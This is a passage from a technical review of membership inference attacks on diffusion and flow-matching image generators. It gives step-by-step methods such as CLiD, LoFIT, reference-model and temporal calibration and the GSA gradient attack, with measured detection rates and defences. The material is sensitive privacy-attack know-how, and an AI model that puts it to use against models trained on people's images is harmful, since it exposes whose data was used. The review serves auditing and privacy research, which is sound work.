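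The training images were already recoverable at that stage. Verma and colleagues repeatedly added some noise to an image and then denoised it. On a CelebA model where only 0.1% of ordinary outputs were copies of training images, 500 cycles turned more than 30% of the images into copies. The number of training steps before the signal appeared grew in proportion to the size of the training set. For a fixed batch size, the signal therefore depends more on the number of passes over the data than on the number of steps, so a developer who makes only a few passes over a very large collection may stop before much of the signal develops.

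### Adding a little noise instead of none

SimA adds no noise, and SimA-MC adds the full amount for the chosen level. Li, Chen and Fan (2025), in *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection*, tried an amount in between:

1. Mix noise into the suspect image by the usual formula at t = 80, but with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1.
2. Query the denoiser, take a DDIM step down of 10 levels, and repeat until there are five noise predictions.
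3. Compute the average distance between pairs of predictions.

The attack treats a small average distance as evidence of membership. Like SecMI, it tests whether predictions agree, but it needs five queries instead of 12. Li and colleagues argue that a little noise keeps the image within the region the model has memorized, while the full amount of noise pushes it out.

The amount of noise made a large difference. On CIFAR-10, the attack had an AUC of 0.957 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.806 with the full amount of noise. At 1% FPR, it caught 28.7% of members in the main test with five predictions, and 25.5% with two. Its AUC is higher than any that Do and Alabi report on CIFAR-10, while its TPR is below that of DIME with 11 queries. However, nobody has compared the two attacks on the same model. The attack's TPR was much lower on CIFAR-100, where it caught 9.7%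 of members and SecMI caught 9.3%.

On the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, the AUC fell to 0.652. The attack caught 8.0% of members at 1% FPR, while the plain loss attack caught 23.7%. Li and colleagues took members from LAION and non-members from MS-COCO, so neither number separates the effect of membership from other differences between the datasets.

### Distortion in a latent model's decoder

Stable Diffusion and other latent models raise a further problem for attacks that measure the size of a noise prediction. The prediction is an array of latent values, and its size weights them all equally, even though a small change in one value may visibly alter the decoded picture while the same change in another barely affects it.

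Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space*, measured this stretching. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the decoder's output with respect to the latent z, the local distortion is

√det(JᵀJ)

which is the factor by which the decoder expands a tiny volume around z. They approximated it from the 20 largest stretching factors, sorted the images into four groups by distortion, and ran SimA separately within each group. The attack had a higher AUC in the groups with more distortion. The effect was large on CIFAR-10 and small on CelebA, where all the faces have similar distortion. On ImageNet, the order of the groups held only above a noise level of about 70.

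On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, images with more fine detail have higher distortion. But each comparison was between members and non-members with similar distortion, so the difference in scores is not simply due to a difference in detail.

The finding also led to a way of improving existing attacks. For each latent value, Rao and colleagues estimated how strongly it affects the decoded picture. They then dropped the 40% of values with the least effect before computing the attack's score. This raised the AUC of the loss attack, SecMI, PIA and SimA on all six datasets they tried. SimA's results changed as follows:

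| Target model | AUC, before and after | TPR at 1% FPR, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Latent model, CIFAR-10 | 0.891, 0.913 | 19.9%, 24.6% |
| Latent model, CelebA | 0.847, 0.882 | 11.1%, 17.0% |
| Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on Pokémon | 0.935, 0.948 | 20.4%, 52.0% |
| Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on MS-COCO | 0.937, 0.969 | 29.8%, 49.4% |
| Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on Flickr30k | 0.700, 0.736 | 2.6%, 3.5% |

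Dropping a random 40% of the values lowered SimA's AUC on every dataset, so the gain depends on which values are dropped. On ImageNet, SimA's AUC was 0.547 when only the 10% of values with the least effect were kept. The large gain on the Pokémon model is less certain than the others because that test had only 417 non-members.

The filter requires no extra queries to the denoiser, but to compute gradients through the decoder, the attacker needs its weights. Anyone can download these weights if the model reuses Stable Diffusion's decoder.

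## Correcting for how hard an image is

The loss attack, SecMI and PIA apply the same threshold to every image, so a plain image from outside the training set can look more like a member than a detailed training image does. Joseph and Hoshen measured this problem on four small models, at a noise level well suited to the attack. On average, members' loss was about a third lower than non-members'. But within each group, the loss varied by a factor of about 1.5 per standard deviation, enough to hide the effect of membership on many images.

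LiRA corrects for image difficulty by training many shadow models, while Tang and colleagues' quantile regression learns a separate threshold for each image. Four other corrections take less preparation, but most need something an attacker may not have.

| Correction | What it does | What the attacker needs besides grey-box access |
|---|---|---|
| CLiD | Compares the loss with and without the caption | The image's caption, and a shadow model to set the weights |
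| Frequency filtering | Discounts errors in fine detail | Two filter settings |
| Reference-model calibration | Subtracts the log-loss of the model before fine-tuning | That earlier checkpoint |
| Temporal self-calibration | Subtracts the average log-loss at two neighbouring noise levels | A noise level that suits the way the developer trained the model |

### CLiD: the loss with and without the caption

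Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference on Text-to-image Diffusion Models via Conditional Likelihood Discrepancy*, argue that a text-to-image model overfits the link between a picture and its caption more than it overfits the picture itself. Their attack, CLiD, therefore measures how much the caption helps the denoiser. If L(x, c) is the average loss on image x with caption c, and c* is a shortened or empty caption, the basic quantity is

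D(x, c, c*) = L(x, c*) − L(x, c)

A large difference counts as evidence of membership. A hard image tends to have a high loss with either caption, so subtracting removes part of its difficulty. The attack has four steps:

1. Make four reduced captions. One is empty, and the others have some of their most important words blanked out.
2. Draw three combinations of noise and noise level. For each, compute the loss with the original caption and with each reduced caption, which takes 15 queries.
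3. Average the differences D and combine them with the ordinary loss: α · S(average D) − (1 − α) · S(L(x, c)). The function S puts both quantities on the same scale.
4. Classify the image as a member if the result is above a threshold.

Zhai and colleagues choose α and the threshold on a shadow model, so the attacker doesn't need to know any of the target's members.

Zhai and colleagues tested CLiD on Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 2,500 MS-COCO images. Earlier work had typically trained such models for 150,000 steps, but they also tried a setting they considered realistic, with 50,000 steps and the random crops and flips that the standard training script applies.

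| Attack on the MS-COCO model | TPR at 1% FPR, 150,000 steps | TPR at 1% FPR, realistic setting |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 32.3% | 1.9% |
| SecMI | 50.6% | 3.9% |
| CLiD | 99.1% | 67.5% |

CLiD probably holds up better because developers often vary the pictures during training but rarely the captions. Varying the captions didn't help much, since CLiD still caught 55.7% of members when Zhai and colleagues had a chatbot rephrase them before training. Shuffling half of the captions among the images defeated the attack but made the model's pictures clearly worse.

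Whether the attacker knows the training caption matters much more. With captions generated by BLIP, CLiD caught only 19.8% of members in the realistic setting. That was still better than SecMI's 3.3% with the same captions, but a photographer who doesn't know the training caption loses most of CLiD's advantage.

Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, get more out of the same kind of comparison. Let r be the error in the predicted noise with the original caption, and δ the change in the prediction when another caption replaces it. The difference in loss is then

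‖r + δ‖² − ‖r‖² = 2 r·δ + ‖δ‖²

The last term, the size of the change, barely distinguishes members from non-members. On its own it had an AUC of 0.503 on one fine-tuned model and 0.487 on another. The LoFIT attack drops this term and averages r·δ / ‖δ‖ over many captions, noise levels and noise draws. A negative value means that moving slightly towards the other caption's prediction would reduce the error. The model has less room for such improvement on members, so a high score is evidence of membership.

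On a model that Cha and colleagues fine-tuned on MS-COCO, LoFIT caught 47.8% of members at 1% FPR and CLiD caught about 7%. LoFIT used 752 queries per image. With the empty caption as the only alternative, it used 32 and still caught 28.7%. CLiD's result is about a tenth of what Zhai and colleagues reported. One likely reason is that this model had only 1,000 weight updates, in batches of 256 images, and so had fitted its training set less closely. Cha and colleagues also shortened the captions differently. LoFIT also needs the true caption. Its AUC on this model fell from 0.954 to 0.669 with machine-written captions.

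### Frequency filtering: discounting fine detail

Without a caption, an attacker can try to correct for difficulty using the image alone. Lian and colleagues took the images that the loss attack misclassified on a model fine-tuned on MS-COCO and split each one into slowly varying components, such as large shapes and smooth areas, and rapidly varying ones, such as edges and texture. The rapidly varying components made up 60% of the total in the members that the attack missed, but 42% in the non-members that it wrongly flagged as members.

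Their correction can be added to any attack that measures a distance between a prediction and a target. It applies a Fourier transform to both, multiplies every component beyond a certain frequency by a factor w, and transforms them back:

F(x) = IFFT(FFT(x) · β), where β = w beyond the cut-off frequency and 1 elsewhere

The attack then measures the distance between the filtered versions, which is the same as filtering the error because the Fourier transform is linear. Lian and colleagues set w to 0.2, so a squared error in fine detail counts for 4% of its original value. The filter requires no extra queries.

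| Attack on the MS-COCO model | TPR at 1% FPR, before and after filtering | The same, with half as many training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 4.8%, 42.0% | 1.6%, 5.4% |
| SecMI | 16.8%, 27.4% | 3.6%, 4.8% |
| PIA | 5.2%, 16.6% | 0.8%, 2.2% |

Lian and colleagues used this same dataset to illustrate how to choose the filter's settings, but the filter improved the loss attack across the whole range they recommend. The attack's AUC was 0.879 without the filter and at least 0.94 throughout that range. The gains depend much more on how long the developer trained the model than on the filter's settings, and the filter had only a modest effect on the original Stable Diffusion models.

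Fine detail is only one reason an image can be hard. Joseph and Hoshen also list complex layouts and unusual subjects, which a frequency filter can't remove. Their two methods don't rely on any assumption about why an image is hard.

### Why a logarithm removes difficulty

Joseph and Hoshen assume that difficulty multiplies the loss. If H(x) is the difficulty of image x, its loss in two different measurements is

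L_a(x) = H(x) · M_a(x) and L_b(x) = H(x) · M_b(x)

where M_a and M_b are what remains once difficulty is taken out. Subtracting the losses directly leaves H(x) · (M_a(x) − M_b(x)), so harder images still get larger differences. Subtracting their logarithms gives

log L_a(x) − log L_b(x) = log H(x) + log M_a(x) − log H(x) − log M_b(x) = log M_a(x) − log M_b(x)

and the difficulty cancels. Suppose that fine-tuning lowers the loss on every member by 20%. The loss on a plain member falls from 0.10 to 0.08, and the loss on a detailed member from 0.40 to 0.32. A plain non-member stays at 0.10, so a threshold on the final loss that accepts the detailed member also accepts the non-member. The raw reductions, 0.02 and 0.08, differ by a factor of four. The change in log-loss is −0.22 for both members and zero for the non-member.

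In practice, the attack uses ℓ(x) = log(L(x) + δ), where δ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. CLiD subtracts raw losses, so difficulty that multiplies the loss still affects the size of its differences.

### Reference-model calibration: the checkpoint before fine-tuning

When a developer fine-tunes a public model, the attacker can use the original as the second measurement. The score is

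r_ref(x) = ℓ_fine-tuned(x) − ℓ_original(x)

and a low value counts as evidence of membership. The attacker adds the same noise to the image for both models and needs one query to each. The original does the job of LiRA's shadow models that had not trained on the image, except that somebody else has already trained it. Chen and colleagues had used a similar idea against GANs when they subtracted the error of a second GAN.

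On the MS-COCO fine-tune, the two models' log-losses had a correlation of 0.989, so nearly all the variation between images was difficulty that both models shared. After the subtraction, non-members stayed close to zero while members shifted downwards.

Joseph and Hoshen compared reference-model calibration with CLiD on models fine-tuned with the realistic recipe of Zhai and colleagues. They gave CLiD the true captions but ran reference-model calibration without any captions.

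| TPR at 1% FPR | CLiD, 15 queries | Reference model, 2 queries | Reference model, 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | 64.8% | 90.6% | 96.6% |
| MS-COCO | 44.0% | 96.6% | 98.5% |
| Flickr30k | 47.1% | 96.9% | 99.8% |

CLiD's 44.0% on MS-COCO is well below the 67.5% that Zhai and colleagues reported for the same number of images and steps, but reference-model calibration would beat either figure by a wide margin. These models are still fairly easy targets, because 50,000 steps on 2,500 images means at least 20 passes over the data. A developer who stopped much earlier would leave a smaller change to detect.

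The attacker must know which checkpoint the developer started from and have access to it. For the many hobby models built on Stable Diffusion, anyone can download the original. Joseph and Hoshen leave open how overlap between the original training set and the fine-tuning set would affect the result.

### Temporal self-calibration: neighbouring noise levels

When no earlier checkpoint is available, Joseph and Hoshen's other method compares the same model's losses on an image at different noise levels. A hard image tends to have a high loss at all of them, while membership lowers the loss most in the middle of the range.

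They describe the noise level by its log signal-to-noise ratio, λ = log(ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t)), which is zero when image and noise have equal weight and rises as the image gets cleaner. The score compares a central level λ* with the average of two others at the same distance Δ on either side:

r_temp(x) = ℓ(x, λ*) − ½ · (ℓ(x, λ* − Δ) + ℓ(x, λ* + Δ))

A low value again counts as evidence of membership. The term log H(x) cancels because it appears once with a weight of 1 and twice with a weight of −½. Any linear trend in λ also cancels. If an image's log-loss contains a term b · λ, the central level contributes b · λ*, and subtracting the average of the other two levels removes the same amount. A steady increase in difficulty across the range therefore doesn't make an image look like a member or a non-member.

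For the small models, Joseph and Hoshen set λ* to 0.75 and Δ to 2.5. These values correspond to roughly t = 190 for the centre and t = 60 and 430 for the neighbours on the schedule of Ho and colleagues. They chose distant neighbours because membership also lowers the loss at nearby levels, so subtracting the loss there would remove the signal. With five noise draws at each of the three levels, the attack takes 15 queries.

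| Target model | Best earlier attack tested, TPR at 1% FPR | Temporal self-calibration, TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30.9% (PIAN) | 62.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 6.1% (PIAN) | 12.3% |
| STL-10 | 4.3% (PIAN) | 9.6% |
| Stable Diffusion, MS-COCO | 17.4% (tuned PIA) | 29.2% |
| Stable Diffusion, Flickr30k | 17.1% (tuned PIA) | 30.3% |
| Stable Diffusion, Pokémon | 61.3% (tuned PIA) | 55.8% |

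Measurements on the small models show why the correction works. Subtracting the neighbours' log-losses reduced the average gap between members and non-members by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.26, but it reduced the spread within each group by two-thirds, from 0.41 to 0.14. The logarithm was essential. In a separate test averaged over eight models, the attack caught nearly 26% of members at 1% FPR using log-losses, but with raw losses it did worse than the plain loss attack, which caught about 4%. This is good evidence that difficulty acts roughly as a multiplier on the loss.

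The same trade-off may explain the exception in the table. The Pokémon pictures all look alike, so they differ less in difficulty, and the correction has less to correct but still removes part of the signal. Joseph and Hoshen also attribute PIA's better result to the collection's small size and uniform style. The difference in TPR is uncertain because the test set is small, but PIA also had the higher AUC (0.945 versus 0.914).

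When a reference checkpoint exists, calibrating against it works much better than temporal self-calibration. On MS-COCO, temporal self-calibration identified 29.2% of members after 150,000 training steps, while reference-model calibration identified 96.6% after only 50,000.

The CIFAR-10 result also depends on heavy over-training. After 2,000 passes over the training images instead of 4,000, the attack caught 20.6% of members on CIFAR-10 and only 3.3% on STL-10. Joseph and Hoshen didn't test SimA or DIME either. Do and Alabi report 50.8% for DIME with 31 queries on a different CIFAR-10 model, so the attack's lead over the best grey-box attacks may be smaller than the comparison with PIAN suggests.

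### How the training target moves the leak

The best noise level depends on whether training measures the error in the clean image, the velocity or the noise. Joseph and Hoshen's nine CIFAR-100 models suggest why. All nine mix image and noise along a straight line:

x_u = u · x + (1 − u) · ε

where u runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean image). The velocity is v = x − ε, so the clean image equals x_u + (1 − u) · v and the noise equals x_u − u · v. If a prediction of the velocity is wrong by e, the clean image it implies is wrong by (1 − u) · e and the noise by −u · e. The three training losses are therefore

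- clean-image loss: (1 − u)² · ‖e‖²
- velocity loss: ‖e‖²
- noise loss: u² · ‖e‖²

The clean-image loss gives most weight to errors at the noisy end, and the noise loss to errors at the clean end. If a model memorizes most where its training loss puts the most weight, the leak should move towards the clean end as the target changes from clean image to velocity to noise. The best level for the loss attack moved in just that way:

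| Training error measured in | Where the loss attack had its highest AUC | Loss attack, TPR at 1% FPR | Temporal self-calibration, TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | u = 0.41 | 6–7% | 29–31% |
| Velocity | u = 0.59 | 34–35% | 81% |
| Noise | u = 0.73 | 28–30% | 91–93% |

The ranges cover the three network outputs, which had no effect on where the peak lay. The weights are centred at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but the measured peaks lie closer together. The weights alone therefore don't predict a peak's exact position, which also depends on what the network manages to learn at each level.

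The models in the table were trained without random changes to the images. When models were trained with the usual changes and twice as many passes over the data, temporal self-calibration caught about 6% of members under the clean-image loss, 19% under the velocity loss and 23% under the noise loss. It was still the best attack tested, but an auditor couldn't expect detection rates close to those in the table.

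### Flow-matching models

Flow matching trains a network to predict velocity along a straight line, and its most common form is called rectified flow. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, two widely used image generators, work this way. In 2026, two groups found that the membership signal in such models is strongest near the middle of the line.

In *Where Flow Matching Leaks*, Sesmat, Meseguer-Brocal and Peeters (2026) worked mostly with music and measured how much better a model reconstructs training examples than held-out ones at eleven positions along the line between noise and data. In every model they trained, the difference was close to zero at both ends and peaked once in between. It grew from the first passes over the data, while the loss on held-out examples was still falling, so a developer who stops training as soon as that loss levels off will still leave a signal for an attacker.

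Their explanation starts from the covariance between the velocity and the mixture that the network receives:

Cov(v, x_u) = u · Σ_1 − (1 − u) · Σ_0

where Σ_1 is the covariance of the data and Σ_0 that of the noise. Where this is large, the network can predict much of the velocity with a simple linear rule that works equally well on new examples. Where it is close to zero, the network has to rely on subtler patterns, and it can't tell those that hold in general from accidents of its training set. Sesmat and colleagues place the peak where the covariance is smallest:

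u* = (tr(Σ_0²) + tr(Σ_0 Σ_1)) / tr((Σ_0 + Σ_1)²)

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If all the data values are independent with variance σ_1² and the noise has variance σ_0², the formula reduces to σ_0² / (σ_0² + σ_1²), which is 1/2, the midpoint, when the variances are equal. The proof covers only a linear model and Gaussian data.

On three music collections, the formula predicted peaks at 0.52, 0.37 and 0.42, and each prediction fell within the measured interval. On CelebA, the only image collection Sesmat and colleagues tested, it predicted 0.45, but the peak lay between 0.6 and 0.7. They attribute the error to the encoded faces, whose values are strongly correlated and far from Gaussian. An attacker with an image model should therefore measure the best position instead of calculating it.

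The height of the peak doubled as the number of model parameters rose from 140 million to 880 million, and it was lower for larger training sets. As a demonstration, Sesmat and colleagues trained a small classifier on the reconstruction errors at all eleven positions. On piano recordings, the classifier had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.67 for the error at the best single position and 0.83 for an adapted version of PIA. Training it requires examples whose membership is known, and drawing noise 100 times at each position takes 1,100 queries.

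Rao and Moyer (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, tested pictures. Their score uses the fact that the velocity is the clean image minus the noise. Averaged over N noise draws, the noise nearly cancels, so the predicted velocities should average out to something close to the image itself:

T(x, u) = ‖x − (1/N) · Σ_n v_θ(u · x + (1 − u) · ε_n, u)‖²

On CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the attack worked best at about u = 0.5. On a latent model trained on MS-COCO, it worked best at 0.5 with the averaged score and at 0.4 with a score from a single noise draw. These results, the CelebA result, and the 0.59 that Joseph and Hoshen measured for velocity training suggest searching between about 0.4 and 0.7.

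Rao and Moyer also found a correction for image difficulty that requires no caption, second model or extra query. They save the suspect image as a JPEG and divide the score by the file size, since plain pictures compress better than detailed ones. Dividing is the same as subtracting logarithms, so this correction also treats difficulty as a multiplier. With five noise draws, it raised the TPR at 1% FPR from 3.1% to 27.9% on CIFAR-10, from 1.5% to 16.5% on SVHN and from 5.3% to 50.0% on Tiny ImageNet. However, they say it doesn't apply to latent models, which include most large image generators.

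A developer can weaken the signal by training less in the middle of the line. Rao and Moyer drew more of the training positions from near the two ends, which slowed the rise in the attack's AUC without making the generated pictures worse. When Sesmat and colleagues concentrated training on the middle, the peak was one and a half times as high as with evenly spread positions. But they also point out that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 chose to do this because it improved the model. Rao and Moyer tested their defence on pictures of at most 64 by 64 pixels, so it might reduce a large generator's quality more than their results suggest.

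## Gradient attacks with full access to the weights

An attacker who has downloaded a model can compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights. GSA, the main attack of this kind on diffusion models, identified nearly every member in its designers' tests. It's less clear how much of that success requires the weights, because a theorem about membership inference implies that, under certain conditions, an attacker needs only the loss.

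### Gradients and activations in classifiers

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) developed gradient attacks against classifiers in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the training records, which pushes the gradient on those records towards zero. Training does not directly reduce the gradient on non-members. A large network has far more weights than training records, so small gradients on the training set do not necessarily carry over to new records.

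They trained a neural network to recognise members from the target's output, its loss, the record's true label, the activations of its hidden layers and the gradient for each layer. They then compared the attack's accuracy with different inputs:

| Target classifier | Output only (black-box) | Hidden-layer activations | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 74.2% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
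| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 67.7% | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Hospital records | 63.0% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Shopping records | 67.6% | 67.6% | 73.4% |

Activations added almost nothing to the attack's accuracy, because early layers detect simple features that work equally well on new records, and most of what the later layers reveal about membership also shows in the output. Gradients added 1 to 7 percentage points. The gain on DenseNet is uncertain because the paper's introduction gives the black-box accuracy as 54.5% instead of 67.7%.

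For CIFAR-100, the attacker trained on 25,000 known members, half of the target's training set. An attacker without known members can train shadow models, but Cretu, de Montjoye and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting*, explain why this works less well for internal measurements than for outputs. The neurons in a layer can change places without changing what the network computes, so a feature that one neuron detects in the shadow model may be detected by a different neuron in the target. This mismatch arises mainly because the two models start from different random weights. It badly weakens attacks that use activations, but only sometimes those that use gradients.

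### GSA: one number per layer

Pang, Wang and colleagues brought gradients to diffusion models in *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*. At a single noise level, the gradient of the loss is

∇L = 2 · Jᵀ · (ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε)

where J contains the derivative of every output value with respect to every weight. A grey-box attacker already knows the error in brackets, so what the weights add is J. Two images with the same loss can therefore have different gradients. Pang and colleagues checked this by pairing members with non-members whose losses matched to seven decimal places. Their attack model still separated the two groups.

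The full gradient has as many values as the model has weights, about 114 million for the smaller models they attacked. A classifier trained on so many values would take too much computation and would overfit. GSA, short for "gradient attack based on subsampling and aggregation", reduces them to one number per layer:

1. Choose ten equally spaced noise levels out of the 1,000.
2. Mix random noise into the image at each level and compute the loss.
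3. Backpropagate to get the gradient, and replace each layer's share of it with its squared length.
4. Do the same for members and non-members of the shadow models, and train a classifier on the labelled lists of numbers.
5. Compute the list for the suspect image on the target model and pass it to the classifier.

The squared lengths also avoid much of the problem that Cretu and colleagues describe. Swapping neurons rearranges the gradient values within a layer but doesn't change the sum of their squares.

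GSA has two versions. GSA1 averages the ten losses and backpropagates once. GSA2 backpropagates at every noise level and averages the ten squared lengths for each layer. If g_t is a layer's gradient at level t and ḡ is the average of the ten, the two versions are related by

‖ḡ‖² = average of ‖g_t‖² − average of ‖g_t − ḡ‖²

The left side is GSA1's number for the layer, and the first term on the right is GSA2's. GSA1's number is therefore smaller when the gradients at different noise levels point in different directions, while GSA2's depends only on the gradients' sizes. Extracting the gradients from Imagen, a text-to-image model with about 250 million weights, took nearly six hours with GSA2 and less than two with GSA1.

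An attacker who uses equally spaced noise levels doesn't have to search for the best ones. On a model trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the attack with a search reached an AUC of 0.992 and took about six hours, while the attack with equally spaced levels reached 0.981 in 40 minutes.

### How the target models were trained

Pang and colleagues tested GSA on two models of the type Ho and colleagues introduced and on an open-source version of Imagen that generates 64-by-64-pixel images. For Imagen, they assumed the attacker also has the image's caption. As a control, they trained the same attack classifier on losses instead of gradients, with the same shadow models and number of noise levels.

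| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | MS-COCO (Imagen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 8,000 | 8,000 | 30,000 |
| Length of training | 400 passes | 400 passes | 600,000 steps (about 1,280 passes) |
| Shadow models | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Classifier on losses: AUC, TPR at 1% FPR | 0.896, 14.6% | 0.766, 3.4% | 0.746, 7.3% |
| GSA1: AUC, TPR at 1% FPR | 0.999, 99.7% | 0.999, 99.5% | 0.997, 95.4% |
| GSA2: AUC, TPR at 1% FPR | 0.999, 97.9% | 0.999, 96.4% | 0.999, 99.8% |

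GSA2 takes more computation than GSA1 but wasn't consistently better. At a 0.1% false positive rate, GSA1 identified 82.9% of members on CIFAR-10 and GSA2 identified 58.6%. On Imagen, GSA1 identified 62.7% and GSA2 identified 97.6%.

All three targets were heavily over-trained, and the attack depends on this. When Pang and colleagues stopped both Imagen and its shadow models after 200,000 steps, GSA2's ASR was only 60.7%, even though the model had made about 430 passes over its training images. When they trained the target for 400,000 steps and left the shadow models at 200,000, the ASR rose to 84.9%. Training the target for longer therefore mattered more than training the shadow models for the same number of steps as the target.

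The main CIFAR-10 results also come from a model trained without random changes to the images. Random horizontal flips, which many developers use routinely, lowered the AUC from 0.999 to 0.874 for GSA1 and 0.811 for GSA2. RandAugment, which applies stronger random changes, brought both attacks close to guessing, as did training with differential privacy. Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, criticise the reliance on over-trained target models and find that attacks do much worse on large pre-trained models.

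### Gradients, classifier or shadow models

GSA's gain probably does not come from its trained classifier or its shadow models, because the loss-based control attack had both. On the CIFAR-10 model, replacing losses with gradients raised the TPR at 1% FPR from about 14% to over 97%. Random flips widened the gap in AUC by lowering the loss-based attack's AUC to 0.536.

Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2024) provide further evidence in *Tracing the Roots*, using an attack without shadow models. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 images known to be in the target model's training set and 1,000 non-members. Its inputs were the loss at many noise levels and the squared lengths of the gradients with respect to the weights and the image. They report that adding the gradients greatly improved the attack. However, the non-members came from separate collections, so the classifier may partly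 have learned to tell the collections apart.

The tests also showed that a plain loss threshold can mistake generated pictures for members. On a model of celebrity faces, a threshold at t = 300 caught 85.9% of members but also flagged 96.7% of pictures the model had generated, because generated pictures had even lower losses than members. The gradients separated the two groups more reliably, which matters to an auditor who finds a suspicious picture online and doesn't know whether the model generated it.

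An attacker might still do as well as GSA without the weights. The loss-based control received only the size of the denoiser's error at each noise level, but a grey-box attacker sees the whole array of errors and could train a classifier on it, much as the neural version of SecMI does. Pang and colleagues left SecMI and PIA out of their comparison, saying that both depend on DDIM and can't be applied directly to Ho and colleagues' model. But Duan and colleagues had already used SecMI on that model.

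The comparison with LiRA has a different problem, which is that it used only six shadow models. With the same number of shadow models and as much training as GSA, LiRA had an AUC of 0.71 and caught 1.5% of members at 1% FPR. If each shadow model trained on half of the images, LiRA would have had to estimate a mean and a variance from only about three losses in each group. It did worse than the simple classifier on losses, which suggests that these estimates were poor. The test shows that GSA needs fewer shadow models than LiRA, but it doesn't show that gradients contain more information than a loss properly corrected for image difficulty.

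### When the loss is enough

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, asked what the best possible attack would use. They treat training as a random process that could have ended with many different sets of weights, and assume that the probability of ending with the weights θ is proportional to

exp(−(sum of the losses on all training images) / κ)

where κ, the temperature, measures how random the training is. Lower total loss makes a set of weights more likely, and two sets with the same total loss are equally likely, however different they are otherwise.

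Suppose the attacker knows the rest of the training set and wants to test one image x. Adding x to the training set multiplies the expression above by exp(−ℓ(θ, x)/κ), where ℓ(θ, x) is the model's loss on x. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so the likelihood ratio for membership is

exp(−ℓ(θ, x)/κ) / average of exp(−ℓ(θ′, x)/κ) over models θ′ trained without x

The ratio depends on the target's weights only through the target's loss on x. Its logarithm is (τ(x) − ℓ(θ, x))/κ, where τ(x) is roughly the typical loss on x among models that haven't trained on it. The best attack flags x if the target's loss on it is far enough below τ(x). When the attacker doesn't know the other training images, Sablayrolles and colleagues average the resulting probability over the possible sets of those images. They conclude that white-box access gives no advantage over an optimal attack that uses the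 loss. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* still cites this result in 2026 as one reason to study only black-box attacks.

In their theorem, Sablayrolles and colleagues call an attacker black-box if they can see the loss. Seeing a diffusion model's loss requires grey-box access, so the theorem does not show that finished images reveal as much as the weights.

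The optimal attack also needs τ(x), a separate threshold for every image, which is the difficulty correction that LiRA is meant to estimate. GSA could therefore beat an uncorrected loss attack even if the theorem's assumption were exactly true, because the gradients might help its classifier account for how hard each image is. Sablayrolles and colleagues found something similar when they attacked a simple classifier of trucks and boats. An attack that used gradients to approximate the optimal score was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 54.4% for a single threshold on the loss. The gradient attack required a reference model whose weights could be compared directly with the target's, so they ruled it out for neural networks.

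### Why ordinary training may break the assumption

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, argue that the assumption doesn't describe how developers train networks. It fits a procedure that adds specific noise to the weights and shrinks the step size towards zero. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes a limited number of sizeable steps, and its randomness comes from which training examples are in each batch.

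Diffusion models also depart from the assumption in other ways. Ho and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that scales the step for each weight separately, and kept a running average of the weights. A developer who makes only one pass over a huge collection also stops long before the starting weights and the order of the images no longer affect the result. The assumption is therefore doubtful for diffusion models, but we can't infer from this how much an attacker could gain from the weights.

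Suri and colleagues derived a different optimal score for stochastic gradient descent. Besides the loss, it contains two main terms:

I_1 = ‖H⁻¹g‖² / n and I_2 = 2 · (H⁻¹g_rest) · (H⁻¹g)

Here g is the gradient on the suspect record, g_rest is the average gradient on the other training records, n is the number of records, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. H⁻¹g estimates how far and in which direction the weights would move if the record counted for more in training. I_1 measures the size of that movement, and I_2 measures how closely it agrees with the influence of the other records. An attacker needs the weights to compute either one.

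In tests on very small classifiers, an attack based on this score had an AUC of 0.703 on shopping records, compared with 0.644 for LiRA with 127 reference models. It caught 13.7% of members at 1% FPR, compared with 4.7% for LiRA. The gain on pictures of clothing was small, and LiRA did better on handwritten digits.

The attack requires knowledge of every other record in the training set, which gives it an advantage that LiRA lacks. To separate the effect of this knowledge from that of the weights, Suri and colleagues gave a loss-based attack the same knowledge and compared the two on a smaller set of shopping records. The loss-based attack had an AUC of 0.737, and the attack with the weights had 0.791. This is better evidence for the value of the weights than GSA's comparison with losses, but it comes from networks with a single hidden layer of 32 neurons.

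The derivation is also hard to apply to diffusion models. It assumes that training has settled near a minimum of the loss and that removing one record barely changes H. For the 114-million-weight models that Pang and colleagues attacked, H would have about 13 quadrillion entries. Suri and colleagues can approximate the products they need without storing H, but this took 85 seconds per record even on one of their small classifiers. The attack became much weaker without knowledge of the other training records, so it suits a developer checking their own model better than an artist who has downloaded the model.

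## Attacks that see only generated images

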